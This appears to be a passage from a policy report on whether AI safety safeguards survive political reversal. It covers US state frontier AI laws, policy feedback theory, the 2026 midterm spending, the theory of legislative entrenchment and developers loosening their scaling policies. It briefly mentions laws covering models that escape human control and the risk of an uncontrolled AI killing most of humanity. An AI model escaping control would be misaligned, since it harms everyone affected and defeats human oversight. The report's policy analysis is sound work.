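States have often retreated from AI regulation without federal intervention. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill than the later SB 53. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down. Eight of California's members of Congress had urged Newsom to reject it, calling the dangers "hypothetical", and OpenAI also opposed it.

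Newsom objected that the bill focused on the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models but asks less of their developers. This suggests the burden on companies mattered at least as much as his stated reason. SB 53 also lost an audit requirement in the legislature, and *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill.

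After the OpenAI hack, Wiener said SB 1047 would have covered it. He has an interest in saying so, but outside audits might have found the weakness in OpenAI's test environment earlier. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to write new AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). He leaves office in January 2027, and the next governor can revoke the order as easily as Trump revoked Biden's.

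New York weakened its law after the legislature had passed it. The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The final law dropped that ban and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. Some changes strengthened the law, including a lower threshold for catastrophic harm (50 deaths instead of 100) and coverage of models that escape human control.

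Colorado went furthest, passing the first broad state law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job or a loan. The law passed in May 2024 and was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that they had repealed it by mid-July, although a federal proposal still targeted it by name. Democrats controlled both the governor's office and the legislature throughout.

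Industry pressure and second thoughts about cost explain these retreats better than voters replacing a government, which had little to do with them. Such pressures can affect every state at once. But Colorado's law is an imperfect guide to the others. It put duties on many ordinary businesses, including those that only used AI, whereas the frontier laws apply to a handful of rich developers that already do much of what the laws require. The frontier laws therefore have fewer opponents, partly because they require less.

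### How much protection the states add

Several state laws make it less likely that a reversal will remove all protection. Suppose each of the three states has an 80% chance of keeping its law over four years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one law survives is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The real figure is lower because the states face the same lobbying. If there is also a 20% chance that Congress preempts all three without an adequate replacement, the chance of keeping at least one falls to about 79%, slightly below the 80% for a single state law that Congress leaves alone.

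Even this overstates the protection, because the laws aren't interchangeable. Only Illinois requires an outside audit, so if it repealed that requirement, none of the three laws would require one. California's law matters most because many leading developers are based there, and it is the only one of the three that has been in force for most of 2026.

All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed their laws, which makes the laws fairly safe from a Republican victory in Washington. But the Democrats in any of these states could repeal or weaken their law by a simple majority, whereas repealing a federal law usually takes 60 votes in the US Senate. California also elects its attorney general, so even if its law survives, voters could choose one who is unwilling to enforce it.

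The penalties are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that just meets the $500 million threshold, and an even smaller share for the biggest developers. Under the earlier formula, a company that cared only about money wouldn't spend $10 million on compliance to avoid one such fine, even if it were certain to be caught. A court could count several violations at once, and bad publicity might cost more than the fine, but the laws still depend heavily on developers wanting to look responsible.

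The states also lack experts. Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* reports that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", which suggests that it had few. Outside auditors could help, but California's new registry of them doesn't have to open until 2029. The new laws mainly govern who may carry out an audit and don't create an audit duty like the one in Illinois.

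States lack the power to fill some gaps. State officials can't normally use the NSA's classified hacking benchmarks to check a developer's claims. They also can't restrict exports, which is how the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's models offline. Other states can add pressure, as Pennsylvania's Republican attorney general did by joining a 15-state coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI after the hack, but most of those states have no frontier law to enforce. State laws can keep some information coming when federal interest fades, and a determined attorney general can go further under general consumer law, but neither can replace a federal body that tests the models itself and can stop a release.

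## Can safeguards create a constituency that defends them?

The legislatures of California, New York and Illinois can repeal their frontier AI laws, and Congress can repeal any law it passes. A safeguard is more likely to last if somebody would fight to save it. Some policies create defenders by giving people something to lose, while others create opponents. Political scientists call both effects policy feedback.

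### How policies shape politics

Paul Pierson's 1993 article *When Effect Becomes Cause* describes two ways policies affect politics. They give people resources and incentives, and they give them information that affects how they interpret politics. For example, pensions for Union veterans of the American Civil War gave them an incentive to join the Grand Army of the Republic, which grew along with the pensions and lobbied Congress for larger ones.

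People also make plans that depend on a policy. A worker who expects a state pension saves less, and so has more to lose if the government cancels it. But people will defend a benefit only if they notice it and know which policy it comes from.

Patashnik (2008), in *Reforms at Risk*, followed major American reforms after they became law and argues that those that last break up the old interests around a policy and rearrange its politics. Airline deregulation in 1978 did this. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares and routes, and airlines rebuilt their networks around hubs, so going back would have been very disruptive. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many tax breaks in return for lower rates, but it left in place the lobbyists and congressional committees that had produced those breaks, and Congress has since added many new tax breaks.

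Kelman (2008) notes in *How to sustain reforms* that the book focuses on reforms made for the general public without the support of powerful interest groups. Most AI safety rules fit that description.

Feedback can also destroy a policy. In 1988 Congress extended Medicare, the health insurance program for older Americans, to cover very expensive illnesses and charged better-off retirees an extra tax to pay for it. Many of them already had private coverage, and the tax started before most of the benefits. Retirees protested so fiercely that Congress repealed most of the law the next year.

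### The Affordable Care Act

For years, policy feedback seemed to have failed for the Affordable Care Act. In *Unraveling from Within?*, Oberlander and Weaver (2015) asked why the law's coalition had not grown stronger, although tens of millions of people could benefit from it. In *The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback*, Galvin and Thurston (2017) criticized the party for assuming that successful laws would produce loyal voters.

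In July 2017 the Senate rejected repealing Obamacare without a replacement by 45 to 55, with seven Republicans opposed, according to Pear and Kaplan's *Senate Rejects Slimmed Down Obamacare Repeal as McCain Votes No* (2017). Two days later a narrower bill lost by 49 to 51 because the Republicans John McCain, Susan Collins and Lisa Murkowski voted with the Democrats. That bill would have left 16 million more Americans uninsured, according to AP's *Senate rejects 'skinny repeal' of Obamacare* (2017).

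The threat of repeal seems to have created some of the support for the Affordable Care Act that the law itself had not. *Policy Threat, Partisanship, and the Case of the Affordable Care Act* (Mettler, Jacobs and Zhu, 2022) uses a national panel surveyed five times between 2010 and 2018. Once Republicans had the power to repeal the law, support rose among people with low incomes and people who had not previously noticed the law affecting their own lives. Mettler and colleagues argue that this happened because a threat makes people pay attention to a benefit, and because people react more strongly to losing something than to gaining it.

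The study explains public opinion better than it explains the three senators' votes. McCain also objected to the rushed procedure. Some Republican governors opposed repeal because their states had used federal money to expand Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes. The law had therefore gained supporters in state government as well as among patients.

These defenders saved the insurance but not the rest of the law. Besides ending the penalty for being uninsured, Congress repealed three of the law's taxes in 2019, including one on medical devices, with votes from both parties. Even the insurance can be cut back, although Brookings' *Obamacare's popularity is the Republicans' problem* calls benefits like these "almost impossible to repeal or shrink". In July 2025 Congress added a work requirement for many adults covered by the Medicaid expansion. Democrats then shut the government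 down for 43 days over extra insurance subsidies, which expired anyway.

The losses are more relevant to AI than the rescue is, because a duty to test models, like the penalty and the taxes, imposes a cost without giving anyone a benefit they can see.

### The clean energy credits

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 offered tax credits for wind and solar power, batteries and electric cars. Its supporters hoped that new factories in Republican districts would protect it from a Republican government. The factories came, and CNN calculated in June 2024 that nearly 78% of the announced investment had gone to districts with Republican representatives. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the credits.

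Nearly all of them voted that July for the budget law that cut back the credits. The House passed it 218 to 214, with only two Republicans against. The credit for buying an electric car ended on September 30, 2025. Wind and solar farms could still qualify if construction began by July 4, 2026, or if they were operating by the end of 2027. The cuts saved the government roughly $500 billion over ten years, which helped pay for tax cuts that Republicans wanted more.

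The investment did provide some protection. A few Republican senators from states with a lot of wind or solar power got a more lenient deadline and the removal of a proposed new tax on such projects. Credits for nuclear power, biofuels and carbon capture survived, and those industries had long had Republican support.

The health law's beneficiaries were already using their insurance, and repeal would have taken it away. Many of the clean energy factories had only been announced, so the people who would have worked there didn't know they were losing a job. Congress also spared projects that were already under construction, which left the companies with the most money at stake with less reason to fight.

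Luck also mattered, because both votes were close. Three Republican senators voted against their party each time. The party had 52 seats in 2017, which left 49 votes for its bill. It had 53 in 2025, which left 50, and Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. One more seat in 2017 or one fewer in 2025 could have changed the result. The three senators in 2025 opposed the bill mainly because of the Medicaid cuts or the national debt, rather than to defend clean energy.

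### Who would defend an AI safeguard?

Suppose a testing rule eliminates a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of a disaster that would cost Americans $10 trillion. The rule is worth $10 billion a year, or about $30 per person. If it costs five developers $20 million a year each, they all have good reason to pay for lobbyists, while hardly anyone would write a letter for $30. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is typical of safety rules. And if the rule works, no disaster happens, so nobody can tell whether the rule or good luck was responsible. The rule's defenders will probably have to be people with some other stake in it.

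**Evaluators and auditors** would lose income if safeguards were repealed. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress made listed companies pay outside auditors to check their financial controls. That duty has lasted more than 20 years, although Congress exempted the smallest companies in 2010 over the audit industry's objections. AI auditing is a far smaller business. If ten developers paid $5 million a year each, the industry would earn $50 million a year, less than half of what one political group opposed to strict AI rules had raised by June 2026. Auditors also have more reason to defend the audit requirement than to insist that audits be demanding.

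Insurers have a better record of defending safeguards. In 1977 the Carter administration ordered carmakers to install airbags or automatic seat belts, and in 1981 the Reagan administration canceled the rule before it took effect. State Farm and other insurers, which pay for injuries in crashes, sued. In 1983 the Supreme Court held that the government had not justified the repeal, and in 1984 the government issued a new version of the rule. The people the airbags would save could not have organized to defend the rule, because nobody knew who they were.

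Insurers will defend AI safeguards only if they have to pay for the damage AI causes, and so far many are trying to avoid that. Verisk, whose standard policy wording many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A law that required frontier developers to carry liability insurance would give insurers a reason to care whether the developers test their models.

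Security agencies outlast presidents and have large budgets. The NSA's wish for access to all AI models suggests that at least one agency would fight to keep some kind of testing. But it would defend its own access rather than public reporting, and it has little interest in risks outside national security.

**Companies that already comply** with a rule may want to keep it so that competitors can't save money by ignoring it. Several heads of AI companies now call for legislation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an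 industry shapes rules to suit itself.

Sacks has a point, since a rich developer can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than a new competitor. But the waiting period would mostly bind the leading companies, including Anthropic. A company can also defend a safeguard effectively for selfish reasons, as long as those reasons last, but its interests may change with its position in the market. OpenAI opposed California's strict safety bill in 2024 and supported the state's auditing laws in 2026, while its president was among the biggest donors to the campaign for light regulation.

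**Staff of AI companies** know what happens inside the companies, which compete hard to hire them. In July 2026 more than 1,100 signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter shows demand for a new policy but not yet policy feedback, because no rule had given the signers anything to defend. The whistleblower protections in California and Illinois might give staff something to defend, since an employee who relies on them would be in danger if the state repealed them. But many employees also own shares that a strict rule could make less valuable.

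**Parents' groups** can point to identifiable victims. In September 2025, parents whose children had died by suicide after long exchanges with chatbots testified in the US Senate. That July, worries about children had helped turn senators against a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Few of these parents are campaigning about biological weapons or loss of control, so a government could keep the rules protecting children and drop those for frontier models. Putting both in one law would make that harder, but it could delay the law, as a dispute over copyright delayed Britain's AI bill.

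**State officials** defend their own authority, as the Republican governors did over Medicaid. In early 2026 the White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia made an issue of the industry's political spending and won his race for the state senate in June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). One victory in Utah is weak evidence, but 36 attorneys general from both parties also opposed federal preemption in 2025. State officials may do less to defend a federal safeguard, especially one that replaces their own laws.

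Insurers and state officials look like the most useful of these defenders, because they can go to court and don't depend on AI companies for their income. Congress would first have to make insurers liable and leave the states some power worth defending.

### What voters think

Most Americans in both parties think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (October 2026) reports that 64% of all adults hold this view, while 8% think it is developing too slowly. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety even if that slowed development. A new government would therefore find it harder to present the repeal of an AI safeguard as a promise kept to its voters than the repeal of the Affordable Care Act, which never had such support from both parties.

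However, people who tell a pollster they support safeguards may not vote on the issue. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a major or crucial factor in their vote for Congress, but more people named other issues, such as corruption, the cost of living and the Iran war. A politician who weakened a testing rule might therefore lose few votes, unless a recent accident had reminded people what the rule was for.

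### Money in the midterms

Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI regulation in 2026. Leading the Future wants light rules and a single national framework that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who run a venture capital firm, gave it $25 million each. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

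More than a quarter of that went to a single Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost narrowly to Micah Lasher, who had co-sponsored the same act. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. Calvin isn't neutral, but his account resembles what happened to the health law, which gained support when its opponents threatened it.

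The networks then avoided close races. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's largest expenditure in such a race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for Senate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who had called her "Data Center Darline".

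Opponents of the AI industry were more willing to talk about AI than the industry's own groups were. *The AI Election* (2026), by Tech Oversight, a group that campaigns against the big technology companies, counted 136 races with ads about holding those companies accountable. It had found only two ads mentioning Big Tech between 2020 and 2024. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* reports that most ads from the industry's groups dealt with subjects such as health care and the cost of living.

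The results suggest that politicians can defy the industry's money and survive, which makes that money less useful as a threat against legislators who want to keep a safeguard. This doesn't show that supporting AI safety wins elections. It was a bad year for Republicans in general, and most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost. White (2026) reports in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* that Public First spent $960,000 in an Alabama primary on a Republican who then lost the general election.

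Voters were clearest about data centers, which they rejected in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. People can see and hear a data center and worry about its effect on their electricity bills. Their opposition puts pressure on AI companies, but it isn't support for any safety rule. A new government could satisfy many of these voters by blocking construction and still abolish the duty to test models.

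## Should AI safety rules be hard to undo?

Insurers and state officials who defend a safeguard make it harder to repeal, which is good only if the safeguard deserves to last. Lawyers call a rule entrenched when lawmakers have made it harder to change than an ordinary rule of its kind. Albert (2017), in *Constitutional Handcuffs*, stresses that entrenchment ranges from provisional to permanent. Entrenchment reduces correctability, the ability of voters and their representatives to change a rule they judge mistaken.

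### The rights of the living

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use someone else's property without damaging it. Jefferson concluded that no generation could make a perpetual law.

Thomas Jefferson calculated how long a law should last. Using a table of ages at death, he imagined a country where 23,994 people were born every year. Of its 348,417 inhabitants over 21, half would be dead within 18 years and eight months. He concluded that every law should expire after about 19 years, when most of the adults alive at its making would be dead.

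Jefferson anticipated the objection that laws need not expire because each generation can repeal those it dislikes. He answered that factions, bribery, unequal representation and the many checks on legislation can keep a law in force against the majority's wishes.

Madison set out his objections in a February 1790 letter, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*. He argued that the living benefit from what the dead built and owe something in return. Some debts, such as those taken on to repel an invasion, benefit future generations as well as the living. He also feared violent struggles over property whenever the laws were about to lapse. He preferred to assume that people tacitly accept the laws they leave in place.

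The argument about generations has little force against a ten-year AI rule adopted in 2026, since most of the adults it binds in 2036 could already vote when it was adopted. The argument also supports some safeguards, because a right of usufruct lets someone use property but not ruin it. A generation that lets a dangerous model spread leaves later generations with a problem they cannot undo.

### Collingridge's dilemma

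A better reason to keep AI rules easy to change is that the people who write them know so little. In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described the problem now called Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easy to control early on, but nobody yet knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and expensive.

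Collingridge preferred decisions that let people discover a mistake quickly and correct it easily, as Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018). He therefore distrusted large, inflexible projects such as nuclear power and the space shuttle. He also distrusted deference to experts. In the 1930s, a mistaken limit for safe exposure to lead was based on the findings of one leading authority. A legislature that fixes a computing threshold on the advice of a few specialists could make the same kind of error.

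But the dilemma is also a reason not to wait, because the technology becomes entrenched in the meantime. The history of the internet supports both lessons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses that history to argue that early choices shape later ones and that the chance to set up effective rules may not last. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) cites early attempts to regulate cyber activities as examples of overreach.

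The dilemma is also worse for some technologies than for others. Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that governments have controlled pollution from new machines fairly well because the pollutants were familiar. They have managed nuclear power and civil aviation well because a few competent organizations run them and can build in several layers of protection. He lists AI among the hard cases, in which one name covers many capabilities and regulators can easily regulate the wrong thing.

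Parson still favors early controls where waiting would be too dangerous, provided regulators can later tighten them, loosen them or change what they cover. He admits that this would shift some power from elected politicians to experts. He also notes that regulating late works only if the damage can be reversed. Governments could wait until millions of dirty cars were on the road before they began cleaning them up because the air could recover.

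### Losses that no vote can repair

The case for making AI safety rules hard to undo begins with harms that reinstating a repealed rule can't reverse. For example, restoring a testing requirement can't recall a dangerous model's weights once they have been released.

Current majorities may also care too little about the future. Suppose a safeguard costs $30 billion today and prevents an accident that would cost $100 billion in 15 years. A government that discounts the future at 2% a year values prevention at $74 billion and keeps the safeguard. At 10% a year, the value falls to $24 billion, and repeal looks sensible. Politicians who will be out of office in 15 years have a reason to use the higher rate.

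Richard Lazarus, a legal scholar, argued that today's lawmakers could justifiably make it harder for later ones to abandon climate policy, as Levinson and Sachs (2015) recount in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*. He suggested tradable emission permits, whose owners would defend the law, along with treaty commitments and officials shielded from short-term pressure. He rejected a law that nobody could amend as legally doubtful and too extreme.

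A bad rule can also do irreparable harm. If an unnecessary restriction delays a medical discovery by two years, patients whom the discovery could have saved will die in that time.

### Binding a later legislature

American courts hold that one legislature cannot bind the next. Ohio had "permanently established" a county seat at Canfield, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1879 that later legislatures could still move it. *Legislative Entrenchment* (Posner and Vermeule, 2002) argues for abandoning this principle.

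Posner and Vermeule imagine a law that bans bicycles from a park and adds that nobody may repeal either the ban or this added clause without a two-thirds majority. The clause has to cover itself, because otherwise a later simple majority could repeal the clause and then the ban. They argue that such a law would add little to what legislatures already do. A legislature could also keep bicycles out by replacing the smooth paths with gravel, and nobody thinks this is unconstitutional, even though later legislatures would have to pay to repave the paths.

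Defenders of entrenchment see several benefits in it, including more believable promises, more predictable laws and fewer repeated fights over the same subject. The obvious objection is that a bad entrenched law does more harm than a bad ordinary one. They reply that legislatures can already do enormous damage in other ways, for example by closing departments and destroying expertise that took decades to build. This reply is weak, because legislatures' existing power to do harm is a poor reason to give them another that also prevents their successors from repairing the damage.

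One good argument for making AI safety rules hard to undo is that having no rule can bind future governments as tightly as an entrenched rule. If a government allows the release of a dangerous model, its successors cannot undo the effects, however much they spend.

Critics such as Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003), in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, argue that formal entrenchment is different from the lasting effects of ordinary laws and more serious. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003), in *Symmetric Entrenchment*, take a middle position and would generally accept an entrenched law only if it had to pass by the same supermajority needed to repeal it. Wide agreement should improve the law's quality, which helps offset the risk of being stuck with it. Most federal statutes already roughly meet this test, since passing or repealing them usually takes 60 votes in the Senate.

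*The Law and Economics of Entrenchment* (Gilbert, 2019) gives a reason for making laws hard to change that doesn't depend on shortsighted voters. Changing a law forces everyone to adjust, whether or not they supported the change. Suppose a repeal would make 60 people better off by 10 each and 40 people worse off by 10 each, for a net gain of 200. If having to adjust lowers everyone's result by 3, the majority gains 420 in total and the minority loses 520. The majority will still vote for the repeal, although it leaves the group as a whole worse off by 100.

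Gilbert adds that this argument is weaker when a small change is as hard to make as a large one. In that case, an outdated law needs one major overhaul, but entrenchment encourages minor adjustments. This is a serious problem for AI rules because the technology changes so quickly.

Levinson and Sachs doubt that the ban on formal entrenchment achieves much, because politicians can get the same result by other means. Franklin Roosevelt designed Social Security, the federal pension program, so that no later politician could scrap it. In 2011 Wisconsin's Republicans weakened public-sector unions, which mostly supported Democrats, but exempted the unions that had endorsed the Republican governor. Levinson and Sachs find no clear line between such tactics and formal entrenchment.

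How a safeguard is made hard to undo affects how easily it can be corrected. A safeguard that survives because it has won supporters can lose them if it works badly. Weakening its opponents instead removes the people most likely to point out its flaws.

Opponents of AI regulation can use entrenchment too. The ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have blocked the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois later passed. If Congress had been able to require a two-thirds vote to repeal the moratorium, advocates of safeguards would have demanded easier repeal.

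### Two kinds of error

A legislature deciding whether to entrench a rule must weigh the risk that a later government will repeal a sound rule against the risk that entrenchment will keep a bad one in force. An example with invented numbers shows how to compare these risks.

Suppose a rule has a 0.7 probability of being sound. If it is easy to repeal, a later government has a 0.3 probability of repealing a sound rule, which causes a loss of 100. If it is entrenched, a bad rule has a 0.5 probability of persisting, which causes a loss of 20. For simplicity, assume that entrenched sound rules always survive and that bad rules are always repealed if they aren't entrenched. The expected loss is 21 without entrenchment (0.7 × 0.3 × 100) and 3 with it (0.3 × 0.5 × 20).

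If the rule has only a 0.4 probability of being sound and a bad rule causes a loss of 100, the expected loss is 30 with entrenchment and 12 without it, so entrenchment is the worse choice.

| Probability that the rule is sound | Cost of a bad rule | Expected loss without entrenchment | Expected loss with entrenchment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 21 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 21 | 15 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 12 | 6 |
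| 0.4 | 100 | 12 | 30 |

Neither change reverses the answer by itself. The more harm a bad rule would do, the more confident lawmakers need to be that a rule is sound before they entrench it. Entrenchment is better when the probability that the rule is sound is above 0.25 if a bad rule does 20 units of harm, and above 0.625 if it does 100.

The same numbers give some support to the view that reversals are corrections. In the first case, later governments would repeal 30% of all rules because they were bad and 21% despite their being sound, so 59% of repeals would be corrections. In the last case, the share is 83%. Entrenchment is still better in the first case, partly because a mistaken repeal does five times as much harm as a bad rule and partly because only half of the bad rules persist under entrenchment. If later governments repealed just 4% of sound rules instead of 30%, easy repeal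 would be slightly better in that case too.

It therefore matters a great deal how well governments can tell sound rules from bad ones, and their record on AI is mixed. Colorado's legislators repealed their own AI discrimination law after reconsidering its cost, and a two-thirds requirement for repeal might have forced them to keep a law they no longer believed in. Trump revoked Biden's order without any finding that it had failed, though his own 2026 order used a better kind of threshold. A reversal is more likely to correct a mistake if the government has looked at how the rule worked.

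Lawmakers also tend to overrate their own rules, so a party will rarely judge its own law more likely to be flawed than sound. That is a good reason to require wide agreement before making any rule hard to undo, as Rappaport and McGinnis propose.

### Designs in between

Most practical proposals fall between easy repeal and a two-thirds rule. A sunset clause, which gives a law a fixed expiry date, is closest to Jefferson's idea. Posner and Vermeule call it the mirror image of entrenchment. Sunset clauses suit powers that a government could abuse, such as emergency orders to take a model off the market.

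Sunset clauses are a poor fit for basic safety duties because a duty expires if legislators deadlock over renewing it, as could have happened under the draft Great American AI Act. If each renewal had a 70% chance of passing, a duty would have a 34% chance of surviving three renewals. Some temporary laws do last. Levinson and Sachs describe how the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003, which were due to expire in 2010, created political pressure for their extension. But taxpayers could see what they would lose, whereas few voters would notice the end of a testing duty.

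A required review lets lawmakers reconsider a rule without risking that it expires by accident. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends acting on the best available evidence, stating what is uncertain, and revising controls as evidence accumulates. A government can ignore a review, so a law could require a vote on the reviewers' proposals within, say, 90 days. If the vote failed, the old rule would stay in force.

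Computing thresholds show why some details need to be easy to change. Suppose the computing power needed to give a model a certain ability halves every year. A model that would have taken 10²⁶ operations when a law passed would take a tenth as many about three years and four months later, and a threshold fixed at 10²⁶ would miss it. Cheaper chips could also push harmless models above the threshold. The 2026 study also notes that the scale of initial training no longer fully explains gains in capability, so even a well-chosen threshold measures only part of the danger.

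Lawmakers can fix the goal in a statute, such as testing the most capable models before release, and let an agency adjust the computing threshold that determines which models are covered. But the agency could then defeat the goal by setting the threshold too high. Posner and Vermeule mention a similar trick, in which a later legislature gets around a ban on bicycles by defining them as two-wheeled vehicles made before 1900. Raising the AI threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations could exempt nearly every model. Congress could guard against this by requiring that the duty always cover each large developer's most capable model, whatever the threshold.

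A waiting period makes hasty repeal harder but still allows repeal. In December 1787, less than two years before he proposed that laws should expire, Jefferson called the instability of American laws "an immense evil". He suggested a year's wait between the final text of any bill and the vote to pass it, unless two thirds of both houses agreed to act sooner.

Suppose a one-year wait before repeal prevents half of all mistaken repeals, and a bad rule does a tenth of its damage during that year. In the first case above, the wait prevents 10.5 units of harm and causes 0.6. In the last case it prevents 6 and causes 6, whereas full entrenchment would cause a net harm of 18. A waiting period is therefore much safer than full entrenchment for lawmakers who aren't sure how good their rule is.

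In the United States, a later Congress could abolish a safety rule and the waiting period for changing it on the same day. Posner and Vermeule point out that Congress repeatedly voted by a simple majority to raise the deficit limits it had set in 1985. But Congress can impose a waiting period on presidents and agencies, who cannot repeal a statute and have made most of the sudden changes in American AI policy.

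The last option is to make a rule easier to tighten than to loosen. This makes sense if a missing safeguard does more harm than an excessive one. The July version of the FRONTIER Act seems to have done the opposite, by making its computing threshold easier to raise than to lower. But under a strict one-way rule, mistaken restrictions would pile up, and officials might hesitate to impose restrictions they couldn't easily undo. An agency could instead tighten a rule immediately for a year, after which the change would lapse unless the agency confirmed it through full rulemaking. To loosen a rule, the agency would have to publish its evidence and wait.

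Duties to test models, report accidents and publish the results are the best candidates for strong protection against repeal. If they prove unnecessary, developers will have wasted some money, but if a government wrongly repeals them, it also loses the evidence it needs to judge its other rules. Mistaken licensing rules or training bans can cost far more, so there is a stronger case for keeping them easy to change.

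Even that depends on how much harm the ban prevents. In the last case above, entrenchment becomes the better choice again if the loss from repealing a sound rule is above 250 instead of 100. People who think an uncontrolled AI system could kill most of humanity would put the loss far above 250, while people who consider such a disaster fanciful would put it far below. The two groups could agree on every other number and still disagree about whether to entrench the ban.

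## Are companies and other private bodies steadier than governments?

The case against governments as stewards is persuasive only if somebody else would do better. Developers already publish their own safety policies, nonprofits test their models, and standards bodies write guidance for them. None of these organizations has to win an election, but they can still reverse their positions.

### Promises that developers changed

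Anthropic made the strictest promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required different levels of safeguards as models reached certain abilities. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original statement that Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

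Anthropic removed that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise applies if even one competitor has a comparable model without strong safety measures.

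OpenAI and Google have also loosened promises.

| Developer | Earlier promise | Later version | Time in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | June 2018: no "weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose" is to injure people | February 2025: no ban, but "appropriate human oversight" and respect for international law | 80 months |
| OpenAI | December 2023: no release of a model whose risk remains "high" after safeguards, whatever rivals do | April 2025: "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | 16 months |
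| Anthropic | September 2023: a pause if safeguards fall behind | February 2026: a delay only under conditions that depend on competitors | 29 months |

OpenAI attached conditions to its new provision. It promised to confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google explained its change partly by global competition for leadership in AI.

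Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for its retreat when it announced the new policy. It had found that tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the strictest safeguards, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable intelligence services, might be impossible for one company to build alone. And governments had moved slowly, with Washington more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The last reason gives less cause to hope that companies will hold firm when governments don't, because a government's inaction helped weaken this company's promise.

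Competition was behind much of this. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* cites an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if a careful developer pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace. Suppose five developers do equal amounts of work. Four each add 1 point of yearly risk and the careful one adds 0.5, for a total of 4.5. If the careful developer pauses and the others take over all its work, the total rises to 5. If they take over a quarter of it, the total falls to 4.25. In this example, a pause reduces risk as long as the others take over less than half of the work. Nobody knows the real share, and a company that would lose money by pausing has a reason to assume the share is large.

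The timing also fits the problem Kydland and Prescott described, in which a promise is easy to make but hard to keep. On February 10, two weeks before it dropped the commitment, Anthropic reported that its newest model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. The company replies that it preferred to change the policy openly before reaching the higher levels, rather than define those levels in a way that made compliance easy.

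People disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. Karnofsky (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers made no similar ones. The blogger Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders still saw a broken promise. Karnofsky's defense is accurate, but it implies that the pledge was never a credible commitment in North and Weingast's sense, since nothing outside the company prevented it from changing the policy.

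### Promises that developers kept

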